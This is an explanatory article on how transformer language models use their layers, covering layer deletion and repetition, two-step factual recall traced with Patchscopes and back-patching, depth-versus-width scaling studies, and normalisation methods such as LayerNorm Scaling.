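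Prediction ensembling begins about halfway through the model. Lad and colleagues counted "prediction neurons", whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and found that their number peaks at around 85 percent of the depth. As these neurons appear, the lens prediction approaches the final one. To test whether these neurons work together, the team trained classifiers to detect from their activity whether the next token was "-ing". Classifiers that used groups of neurons did better than those that used any single neuron.

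The last stage is residual sharpening. In the final layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the feed-forward updates are largest. In some Pythia models, though, the predictions become more spread out at the end, which may correct overconfidence.

Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative. The stages overlap, and averages over many tokens can hide the path of a particular kind of token. Neuron counts show where certain kinds of neurons are common but don't measure what the model would lose without them. But the split near the middle agrees with the later finding that layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly adjust the current prediction.

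### How other layers compensate

In the third stage, many neurons support the same prediction, so losing a few of them may not change the result. Lad and colleagues think residual connections encourage this redundancy during training, because the model can spread a computation over many short paths through the stack. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because OpenAI trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Its layers also have fewer parameters, so each deletion removes less.

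Later layers can also compensate actively, by changing their output when an earlier layer is removed, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose layers 20 and 24 each add 4 to the score of the right word, and a later layer subtracts half of the total so far. The final score is 8 − 4 = 4. Without layer 20, it is 4 − 2 = 2. Deleting layer 20 lowers the score by only 2, not 4, because the later layer now subtracts less. If layer 24 instead filled any gap up to a fixed total, deleting layer 20 would not change the score.

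If deleting a layer does no harm, the layer may therefore be idle, have a backup, or do something the test doesn't measure. The sudden fall in MMLU scores after heavy pruning is also ambiguous, because the researchers may have reached the first layer the model needed or removed the last of several layers that could do the same job. Healing makes the results harder to interpret, since the new training may rebuild what the deletion destroyed. Gromov and colleagues think it mainly repairs the connections between the remaining layers, because both of their rules for choosing which layers to delete led to similar scores.

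### Reversing, shuffling and running layers in parallel

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compared several larger edits to the same model, mainly the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They kept some layers at each end unchanged and edited all the layers between them, without further training. On the median of five tests, reversing the middle layers did less harm than deleting them, and running them in random order did even less harm. Layers evidently contribute something useful even when their input comes from a different layer than it did in training.

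In the parallel version, every middle layer takes the same early stream as input, and the average of their outputs goes to the top layers. This also beat deletion, except on GSM8K. In one maths problem about the cost of clothes, the edited model set up the right calculation but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Nearly all the edits lowered scores most on arithmetic and reasoning tests, which suggests that some steps of a calculation depend on the order of the layers.

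Feeding the average back through the same parallel layers several times improved the results. Sun and colleagues think some layers contribute only after others have written the right input. Simple arithmetic offers another explanation. If M layers all read the stream h, the average of their outputs is

h + (u1 + u2 + … + uM) / M

where u1 to uM are their updates. The model thus receives only 1/M of the updates' sum on each pass, and needs about M passes to restore its normal size. This fits their finding that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

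Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre one did the most damage, quickly reducing the model's performance to chance, so the middle layers are not interchangeable. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the layer pushed the residual stream away from the states the upper layers received in training, while deleting layers kept the states closer to normal. This explains how a layer can be easy to remove and still differ from its neighbours.

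The results depend on the model. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order.

### Running a block twice without training

Repeating several different layers as a block can have the opposite effect. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes reaching first place in mid-2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models on six tests, without changing any weights. His model ran seven middle layers of Qwen2 72B a second time. He chose these layers using only hard maths questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. He never tuned the model on the leaderboard's tests, so the result is fairly good evidence that the gain was real.

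In a follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, he scanned the 64-layer Qwen3.5 27B. Repeating layers 24 to 34 raised its maths score by 0.120 and its EQ-Bench score by 0.090 (both out of 1), but he had used only 16 questions of each kind. He then measured 397 promising arrangements on 120 maths questions and 139 EQ-Bench scenarios. Among the arrangements that no smaller one could beat, the best repeated layers 26 to 33 and gained 0.028 in maths and 0.101 on EQ-Bench. Repeating layers 24 to 34 was no longer in this group, so its combined gain on the two tests must have fallen from 0.21 to at most 0.13.

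The remaining maths gain is about three questions out of 120, and Ng picked the winners on the same questions he used to report the gains, so some of it may be luck. Repeating layer 33 alone gave 0.095 of the 0.101 gain on EQ-Bench, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that a block of layers works as a unit and must run as a whole.

Ng also suggests why the model can tolerate the jump back. He compared a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Between about layers 10 and 50, the states depended more on the content than on the language. So a layer in this region may receive similar input whether the stream comes from the layer below or from one a few layers higher. The comparison used only four sentences, so it illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

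Others have also found gains, but in different places. *Programs-of-Layers* reports that the best block to repeat in Qwen3 8B was layers 18 to 22. *CircuitProbe* (2026) lists layers 7 to 9 for Qwen2.5 32B, early in its 64 layers, and layers 12 to 14 for Devstral 24B, and cites gains of 5 to 16 percent from earlier work. *One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports a gain from repeating a single layer of a small model, after a search of 667 arrangements. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) often improved models by duplicating the attention sublayers of the first few layers. With no agreed location, each new model needs its own search, and a long search can find an arrangement that scores well by chance.

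A more cautious test found much smaller effects. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried looping every block of layers in Google's Gemma 2 2B and measured the results on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Plain looping lowered the score for every block. Sun and colleagues had also failed to beat the original Llama 2 7B by looping its layers.

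Lys and colleagues then averaged the states before and after each extra pass. With one extra pass, this adds only half of that pass's update, which keeps the stream closer to its usual range. The blocks that worked best were 40 to 60 percent of the way through the model. When these were repeated, Gemma 2 2B's score rose from 68.75 to 69.53 on WinoGrande and from 25.02 to 26.00 on GSM8K, while Llama 3 8B gained on some tests and lost on others. Every gain from plain averaging was smaller than the stated margin of error, but a small real effect is plausible because random noise of the same size did not help and most of Gemma's changes were positive.

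Repeating layers may work better if training prepares a model for it. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating middle blocks at inference consistently improved performance on reasoning tasks and GSM8K in models that had gained layers during training.

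## Questions with two steps: which layers recall facts and which combine them

Completing the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The sentence doesn't mention Texas, so a model that answers with its next token must either work out the state in its layers or reach "Austin" without it, perhaps because Dallas and Austin often appear together in its training text. Such questions directly test whether a later layer builds on an earlier layer's result.

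### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced this sentence through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward sublayers that is easier to interpret, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

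In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features then strengthen features that make the word "Austin" more likely. There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

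The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested it by changing activity inside the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot produce that answer, so the model must use an internal representation of the state.

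The method has several limitations. The substitute reproduces the feed-forward sublayers imperfectly, and the remaining error is uninterpreted. It also copies the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the heads attended there. The tests inside the original model are partly circular because they hold the layers below a chosen point at their altered values, which guarantees that the direct effects there match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

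"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the examples it presents are the successes. The Dallas example shows that a model can chain two facts internally, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show how many layers each step takes, because one feature can stand for the work of several layers.

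### Where a model recalls a fact

Research on open models gives a better idea of the layers involved. In 2022, Meng and colleagues scrambled a sentence's subject with random noise, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the correct fact. Feed-forward sublayers in the middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name. In 2023, Geva and colleagues found that early and middle feed-forward sublayers add facts about the subject at that token. Attention in higher layers then carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

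In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same route in two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They used a method called Patchscopes to see what a vector encodes. In a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, they put the vector in place of the last name and let the model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the vector encoded him. This can reveal information in early layers that the logit lens misses, because the model can use all the layers above to turn the vector into words.

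A correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model reasoned in two steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly without working out the year, because it has seen her name and "United States" in the same texts. Biran and colleagues therefore removed questions that the model could still answer with part of the chain missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

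The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable. The intermediate entity is read at "Imagine", the last token of the first step, and the final answer at the last token of the whole question. In the failed cases, the model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate, correct cases | Final answer, correct cases | Intermediate, failed cases | Final answer, failed cases |
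|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 29.2 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 6.3 | 17.2 |

In all six models, the intermediate entity appears first on average. Each average includes only the cases where Patchscopes detected the entity, so the two columns cover partly different sets of questions. Patchscopes detected the intermediate entity in 46 to 75 percent of the correct cases. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the first position to the last, seven layers at a time, and looked for the intermediate entity at the last position. In 78 to 97 percent of correct cases, at least one of their tests detected information passing between the two positions, mostly in the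 middle layers.

In Llama 3 70B, the predicted word was the top token of a feed-forward update at the last position in 48 percent of correct cases, and of an attention update in 22 percent. This differs from the 2023 account, in which attention delivers the answer. On average, the word first became the top token at layer 68 for feed-forward sublayers and layer 56 for attention. The answer is thus readable before the middle of the stack, and the upper layers then raise the score of the word itself.

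### The second fact must come later

Because layers run in order, a model that identifies Texas in layer 12 can use the fact that Austin is its capital only if that fact is stored in layer 12 or later. If the fact is stored only in layer 8, the model can complete "The capital of Texas is" but fail on the question about Dallas. When a text names Texas outright, early layers can look up its capital, so ordinary training does little to make the model store the fact in later layers too.

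If each fact sits in a single layer and the facts' layers are randomly ordered, the chance that they are in the right order is 1 in 2 for two facts, 1 in 6 for three, and 1 in 24 for four. Adding more layers doesn't change these odds, but storing extra copies does. With two copies of each fact at random depths, a two-step question fails only if both copies of the second fact are in earlier layers than both copies of the first, which has a 1 in 6 chance. Real models don't place facts at random, but the calculation shows that depth helps with chained facts only if the model also stores the later facts in late enough layers.

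Storing extra copies of the same fact uses up weights that could store other facts. Running the same layers again would make the copies unnecessary, since the second pass could use facts stored in layers that the first pass had gone through before it needed them.

Facts taught after pretraining seem especially hard to combine with each other. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, and found that they could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. Perhaps pretraining stores a familiar fact at several depths, while brief further training stores a new one in only a few layers. But the same result would occur if the models had learned the new facts in a form that works only for questions close to the training text.

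### Feeding a late state back into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues tested the ordering explanation on the failed questions. They recorded the vector at one position in a higher layer, then ran the question again and put this vector into a lower layer at the same position. The layers above then processed it as usual. If the model had identified John Lennon too late to look up his wife, this would give it more layers in which to do so.

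Back-patching repaired 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and position. In Llama 3 70B it repaired 57 percent at the last token of the first step and 58 percent at the end of the question. In the four Llama models it worked better at the end of the question, which suggests that the second step failed more often than the first.

These are upper limits, because a failure counts as repaired if any pair of source and target layers gives the right answer. An 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs, and some may help by luck. The number of pairs cannot be the main explanation for the repair rates, though, since the highest rate, 66 percent, came from the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, which has only 496 pairs. A test with an equal number of random changes to the stream would give a fairer baseline. Biran and colleagues also note that the method isn't a practical way to answer questions, because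 nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

The timing data support the explanation less consistently. If late recall caused the failures, the intermediate entity should appear later in failed cases. It does in four of the six models, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appears slightly earlier. Back-patching could also repair a failure in another way, for example by giving the model a second attempt at a lookup that narrowly failed. The results show that a second pass through lower layers often helps, but not that a missing copy of the fact caused each failure.

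### Three and four steps

If models always worked one step at a time, each additional step should push the answer to a higher layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this with Patchscopes on MQuAKE questions of two to four steps, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-J (an older model with 6 billion parameters). They analysed questions for which the model answered the whole question and every step correctly.

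On two-step questions, the intermediate entity and the answer appeared in the expected order in Llama 3 8B. The intermediate entity was readable at the subject by layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last token by layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the final answer was readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity appeared at layer 5.6. This reversal was weaker in GPT-J, where the answer to four-step questions first appeared at layer 9.5, after the first intermediate entity at layer 5.4 but before the later ones appeared at the last token.

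Liu and colleagues explain this as the model recalling likely answers from the wording of the question. The ending "the capital of the country" suggests several cities, and the words before it narrow the choice. Attention in higher layers then selects among the candidates. They tested this early recall by putting vectors from a run with a scrambled subject into the normal run. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer vectors at the last few tokens hurt the answer more than replacing vectors at the subject token, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, the subject token mattered more.

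An answer that is readable early can therefore be a good guess that the model later confirms, rather than the result of four completed steps. The "correct" group may also include questions solved by a shortcut, since it only requires the model to answer each step separately. The finding still rules out the simplest account, in which the number of steps directly sets the number of layers.

The same study found that such chains are unreliable. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59 percent of two-step questions, 41 percent of three-step questions and 41 percent of four-step questions, counting only questions whose steps it could each answer separately. For GPT-J the shares were 44, 27 and 19 percent.

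### A controlled test of depth

These experiments use models that are already trained, so they cannot show what extra layers would add. For *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models of different depths from scratch on artificial maths problems about, for example, backpacks in the classrooms of different schools. Each problem lists relations between quantities in random order, and many of these relations are irrelevant to the question. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small. The models write out each step of the solution.

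The table shows average accuracy over all test sets. Some test sets have problems that require more steps than any in training, for example 28 to 32 steps when the training problems had at most 21. The larger models have about twice as many parameters as the smaller ones.

| Layers | Width, smaller models | Accuracy | Width, larger models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
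| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

The 20-layer model with a width of 576 beats the 4-layer model with a width of 1,920, despite having half the parameters. The gap is much larger on long problems. With 32 steps and the question at the end, the 4-layer model solves 27 percent of problems and the 20-layer model solves 87 percent. But most of the average gain comes between 4 and 8 layers, and going from 8 to 20 adds less than 4 points.

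Depth matters even when the model writes out its calculations. The written solutions contain only the quantities needed for the answer, so the model must work out which ones these are before it writes the first line. If the question asks for X, and X depends on Y, which depends on Z, the model has to trace the chain back from X to Z.

Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on the states at each layer to predict whether a given quantity was necessary to answer the question. At lower layers, the classifiers were accurate for quantities one or two links from the question, and at higher layers for quantities up to eight links away. We would expect this pattern if the layers traced the chain link by link. The researchers caution that a chain of t links does not require t layers, because a single layer may cover several links with lower accuracy. Writing the backward plan into the training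 solutions would also reduce the depth required.

*Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, also cautions that most evidence on how models learn to reason through several steps without writing them down comes from small models trained on artificial tasks. The models of Ye and colleagues were trained only on such tasks, whereas a general language model must use the same layers for every kind of text.

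### What current models manage without writing

Researchers now measure how well models do when they must answer immediately, without first writing out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). The LessWrong post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

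The estimate for Astra is rough because the model solved at least 98 percent of 10 of the task sets. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate on short-answer tasks then fell from 150 minutes to about 19, so it depends heavily on that assumption. Scores on particular tasks are more reliable. In a test of chained lookups, Astra was right every time with up to ten links, and GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent. On competition maths, Astra scored 77 percent and GPT-5.5 39 percent. Astra scored only 31 percent on sudoku and 15 percent on KenKen, a similar number puzzle.

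The jump does not show what a normal stack of layers can do, since TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that Astra has "recurrent depth", which lets it go over a problem repeatedly before answering. Human working time is also a poor measure of sequential steps. A task may take a person half an hour because it involves many small checks, which a model can do in parallel.

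An experiment with filler text supports the same distinction. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions to work in, without lengthening the chain of computation in a single pass. Astra must therefore have been limited partly by how much it could compute in parallel on these problems.

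### Why written steps help

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation in sequence. If it writes "Texas" before it answers, the word becomes an input token that every layer can use, including the early layers that store the capital of Texas. The model then no longer has to identify Texas in layers before the ones that recall its capital.

An 80-layer model that writes 20 tokens before its answer runs 21 passes, so the answer can depend on a chain of up to 1,680 layer applications, compared with 80 if it answers at once. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits to the next pass, although attention can also read the vectors that the model computed at earlier positions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the need to turn intermediate results into words as a bottleneck that models could avoid by passing their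 internal vectors back to the first layer.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

Ye and colleagues found that longer reasoning needs deeper models, while Csordás and colleagues found that the depth score of Llama 3.1 70B did not rise with harder MATH problems or more steps in MQuAKE. These results are compatible because Ye and colleagues studied what depth can do when training requires it, while Csordás and colleagues studied how a general model uses the depth it has.

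The two-step experiments help explain why the depth score is flat. In Llama 3 70B, the intermediate entity first appears at layer 27 and the final answer at layer 31, so a second step adds about four layers on average. These few layers are all in the lower half of the stack, so they would barely change the depth score. On longer questions, early recall of likely answers may let the model handle extra steps without using more layers.

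On MATH, deeper computation is more likely to occur in the planning that Ye and colleagues found at the start of a solution. This planning takes up only a few positions, so a depth score averaged over all positions could stay the same even if the planning reached higher layers on harder problems.

The results suggest that adding layers does not automatically produce longer reasoning. The gains in the controlled test shrank beyond 8 layers, and the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B computes little that later positions need. Running Ye and colleagues' classifiers on a general model of that size would test whether its higher layers also trace longer chains.

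## 32 layers against 64: deeper or wider for the same parameters

The maths models of Ye and colleagues did better with more layers at a fixed number of parameters, but they were not trained on ordinary text. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, ran a similar comparison on general text with 30 pre-norm language models of 2 to 80 layers. Their two largest models are close in size. One has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6.86 billion parameters, and the other has 64 layers, a width of 2,816 and 6.38 billion parameters. The 64-layer model ended with a higher loss (prediction error) of 2.417 nats per token against 2.298, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 11.2 against 10.0.

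The deeper model has 7 percent fewer parameters, which explains only a small part of the gap. OpenAI researchers published a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from a model's size) in 2020, in which loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.076. By that formula, having 7 percent fewer parameters would raise the loss by about 0.013 nats.

### Loss at three sizes

The table lists the twelve largest models in the study. Within each size, developers would pay roughly the same for every shape.

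| Size | Layers | Width | Width ÷ layers | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 2.847 |
| 1B | 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 2.821 |
| 1B | 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 2.839 |
| 1B | 64 | 1,152 | 18 | 2.897 |
| 1B | 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 2.978 |
| 3B | 16 | 3,840 | 240 | 2.553 |
| 3B | 24 | 3,072 | 128 | 2.534 |
| 3B | 40 | 2,432 | 61 | 2.519 |
| 3B | 56 | 2,176 | 39 | 2.585 |
| 3B | 72 | 1,792 | 25 | 2.681 |
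| 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 2.298 |
| 7B | 64 | 2,816 | 44 | 2.417 |

At 1B and 3B, the loss is lowest at a middle depth and changes little around it. The losses of the 1B models with 12, 24 and 48 layers are within 0.026 nats of one another. Fahim and Karim trained each shape once, with the same random seed. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) found that the loss of 58M and 134M models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.016 nats. Small differences between neighbouring rows may therefore be noise, but the losses of the deepest models are too high to be explained by noise.

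The best 1B and 3B models have width-to-depth ratios of 75 and 61, similar to those of Kimi K3 and Granite 4.1 30B. The study tested only two shapes at 7B, so it shows that a ratio of 44 is worse than 128 but doesn't identify the best ratio. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model consistently beat a 9-layer one with the same 1.01 billion parameters. This is consistent with the table, where every 1B model has more than 9 layers. The team did not look for the depth at which adding layers stops helping.

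Fahim and Karim propose a critical depth, beyond which extra layers raise the loss even though they add parameters. Their working formula is 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width. It gives 15 layers at a width of 512 and 22 at a width of 8,192, so Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers at the larger width, would be 3.6 times too deep. But their best 3B model has 40 layers at a width of 2,432, where the formula gives 19. They also propose that critical depth grows as width to the power 0.44. Starting from 15 layers at a width of 512, this puts the critical depth for Llama 3 70B at about 51 layers.

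The direct evidence for a critical depth comes from models with a width of 512. The models with 16, 24 and 32 layers had losses of 3.435, 3.468 and 3.441. The 24-layer model did worse than the 16-layer one despite having 25 percent more parameters, but the 32-layer model nearly matched the 16-layer one. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they only weakly support a general rule.

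### What ten times the compute would buy

Fahim and Karim also state how the best shape changes with training compute C, the total number of operations used in training:

best depth ∝ C^0.12

best width ∝ C^0.34

With ten times the compute, depth would grow by a factor of 10^0.12 ≈ 1.3 and width by a factor of 10^0.34 ≈ 2.2. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 would grow to about 42 layers and a width of about 9,000. Its parameters would grow about 6.3-fold, since they are proportional to depth times width squared. Training compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, so tokens would grow only 1.6-fold. DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended growing parameters and tokens about equally, or 3.2-fold each.

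Fahim and Karim derive these exponents from a formula in which loss depends only on the total number of parameters and the amount of data, not from a fit to the 30 models. Such a formula can determine the best total number of parameters but not how to split them between depth and width. With the constants they list, their final expression also gives about 0.28 for both exponents, not 0.12 and 0.34. The experiments show that very deep, narrow models did worse, but not that width should grow 2.8 times as fast as depth.

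Liu and colleagues found that one part of the loss falls roughly as 1/depth and another roughly as 1/width. For a given number of parameters, the sum of these two terms is smallest when depth and width are both proportional to the cube root of the parameter count. Both terms then shrink as the parameter count to the power −1/3, close to the −0.34 that the Chinchilla study measured. This rule is only approximate, because the fitted exponents for depth and width are not exactly 1.

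Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found that depth should grow faster than width. They trained 152 model shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters, and the best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. The next table restates all three results as the change for a tenfold increase in parameters.

| Source | Layers | Width |
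|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | × 1.4 | × 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| Sun, Yang and colleagues | × 2.9 | × 1.9 |

The models in the last row are tiny by current standards, and they predict single bytes of text from at most 256 bytes of context. The advantage they gain from depth may not hold at billions of parameters. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), developers commonly grow width and depth in a fixed ratio, but earlier theory could not show that this makes the best use of compute.

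### One learning rate for every depth

Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, for all 30 models. The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights at each step. They used standard pre-norm without the special initial weights or scaling that other researchers use to stabilise deep models, and acknowledge that such methods might raise the critical depth.

A shared learning rate can favour one shape over another. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the rate separately for pre-norm models of four sizes, and the best peak rate fell from 0.016 at 58 million parameters to 0.004 at 554 million. Those models differ in both width and depth, so the sweep does not show how the best rate depends on depth alone. Part of the gap between the 32-layer and 64-layer models could still come from a learning rate that suited the wider, 32-layer model better.

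Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of the same width with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, tuning the learning rate at each depth. Perplexity fell at every step, from 13.72 to 13.65, 13.53 and 13.47, and the MMLU score rose from 24.2 to 27.5. But the 32-layer model has 2.56 times as many parameters as the 12-layer one, and its loss is only about 0.02 nats lower.

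They also replaced each layer with the best linear map from its input to its output, and counted the layer as effective if this raised the loss by more than 10 percent. By this count, all 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest were. (The text of the paper gives the 12-layer model a score of 0.75, which would be nine layers.) The threshold is high, since 10 percent of the 32-layer model's loss is about 0.26 nats, more than twice the gap between Fahim and Karim's 7B models. A layer that falls below it can still matter.

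### The curse of depth, step by step

Fahim and Karim blame the failure of deep models on the earliest layers. After 1,000 training steps, they found that gradients shrank from the top of the stack to the bottom, so the first layers received too weak a signal to learn well. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) instead blame the late layers. They use "curse of depth" to mean that late layers contribute much less than early ones, and they trace this to pre-norm.

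Their argument uses σ(l), the standard deviation of the stream's entries at layer l, as a measure of the stream's size.

1. Because of Norm, a small change to the stream reaches the next sublayer divided by σ(l). At σ = 2 the sublayer sees half the change, and at σ = 10 only a tenth.

2. As the layers add their updates, σ(l) grows. For random weights, the variance σ² grows roughly by a factor of 1 + 1/σ(l) per layer. Sun, Song and colleagues prove that the total growth is at least linear and at most exponential in the number of layers.

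3. The sensitivity of a layer's output to its input is at most about 1 + A/σ(l) + B/σ(l)², where A and B depend on the weights. The 1 comes from the identity path. As σ(l) grows, the other terms shrink, and the layer comes closer to passing on its input unchanged.

4. The sensitivity of the whole stack is at most the product of these factors. If σ² grows exponentially, the product levels off at a constant, so further layers hardly affect how the output depends on the input.

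Measurements agree with the first three steps. In a 130-million-parameter pre-norm model, the variance in the last layer reached about 175 within 10,000 training steps. The team computed how each layer's output in Llama 2 7B responds to small changes in its input, and found that late layers pass those changes through more nearly unchanged.

The last step is weaker because it requires exponential growth, and applying the factor in step 2 repeatedly gives slower growth. At σ = 10, one layer raises the variance from 100 to 110, so σ rises to only about 10.5. Since σ gains about half a unit per layer, the variance grows roughly as the square of the depth, and the product in step 4 never levels off. The proof also assumes independent random weights, which trained models don't have. The argument therefore explains why late layers tend to weaken, much as dilution does, but not why they would stop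 contributing.

The two accounts also conflict on gradients. Li and colleagues measured them at the start of training in a 130-million-parameter pre-norm model and found healthy gradients in the early layers and shrinking ones in the late layers, the reverse of Fahim and Karim's result. Weak gradients in the early layers are surprising because the identity path carries the gradient directly to every layer. Fahim and Karim's own derivation does not predict them either, since it starts from an upper limit on the gradient that grows with distance from the output. The two groups used different models and measured gradients very early in training, so neither result shows which layers learn poorly in a finished 7B model.

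Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, describes the choice of normalisation as a trade-off. At each layer, the gradient can pass through the weights or around them along the identity path. In a pre-norm model, the share that passes through the weights falls with depth, so late layers act more like separate shallow networks whose outputs add up than like steps that build on one another. In a post-norm model, which normalises the stream itself, the share stays constant, but the gradient loses rank. It ends up pointing in only a few independent directions, which makes a deep network hard to train. Everett studied feed-forward blocks before training, and the gradient's rank at that point predicted which networks could learn to classify a small set of images.

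### Changing where and how to normalise

Sun, Song and colleagues propose a small change to pre-norm called LayerNorm Scaling. Layer l divides its normalised input by √l, so layer 64 reads the stream at an eighth of the usual size. This is meant to strengthen late layers by slowing the growth of the stream. The growth factor in step 2 becomes 1 + 1/(√l · σ(l)), and the variance grows roughly in proportion to depth. In their 130-million-parameter model, the variance stayed below about 25.

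The table gives their perplexity results. "Failed" means a perplexity above 1,300, which shows that the model learned almost nothing.

| Method | 130M | 250M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 26.73 | 21.92 | 19.58 | 17.02 |
| Post-norm | 26.95 | failed | failed | failed |
| Mix-LN | 26.07 | 21.39 | failed | failed |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 | 18.20 | 15.71 |

Post-norm fails because its gradients vanish in the early layers. According to Li and colleagues' derivation, each normalisation on the stream divides the gradient by σ, and the effect compounds across sublayers. If σ is 1.1 at each of the 64 sublayers in a 32-layer model, the gradient at the bottom is about 450 times smaller than at the top.

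Li and colleagues proposed Mix-LN, which mixes post-norm and pre-norm layers, and it improved their 1B model in a run of 50,000 steps. When Sun, Song and colleagues doubled the run to 100,000 steps, the 1B model failed to learn.

Another option, called sandwich norm or peri-norm, is to normalise both a sublayer's input and its output. This lowered the 130M model's perplexity only slightly, from 26.73 to 26.51. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large dense model from Huawei that combines this design with learned scaling factors on the normalisations. These factors start smaller in deeper models to keep training stable.

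LayerNorm Scaling also lowered the final loss of a 7B model from 2.69 to 2.50 after 20 billion training tokens. This 0.19-nat drop is larger than the 0.12-nat gap between Fahim and Karim's 32-layer and 64-layer models, so normalisation can matter more than shape. Srivastava and Kanan measured a smaller drop, from 2.545 to 2.464, in a 6.7B model after 11.7 billion tokens. *IMU-1* (2026) uses the method in a small language model and predicts that it will help more in deeper models.

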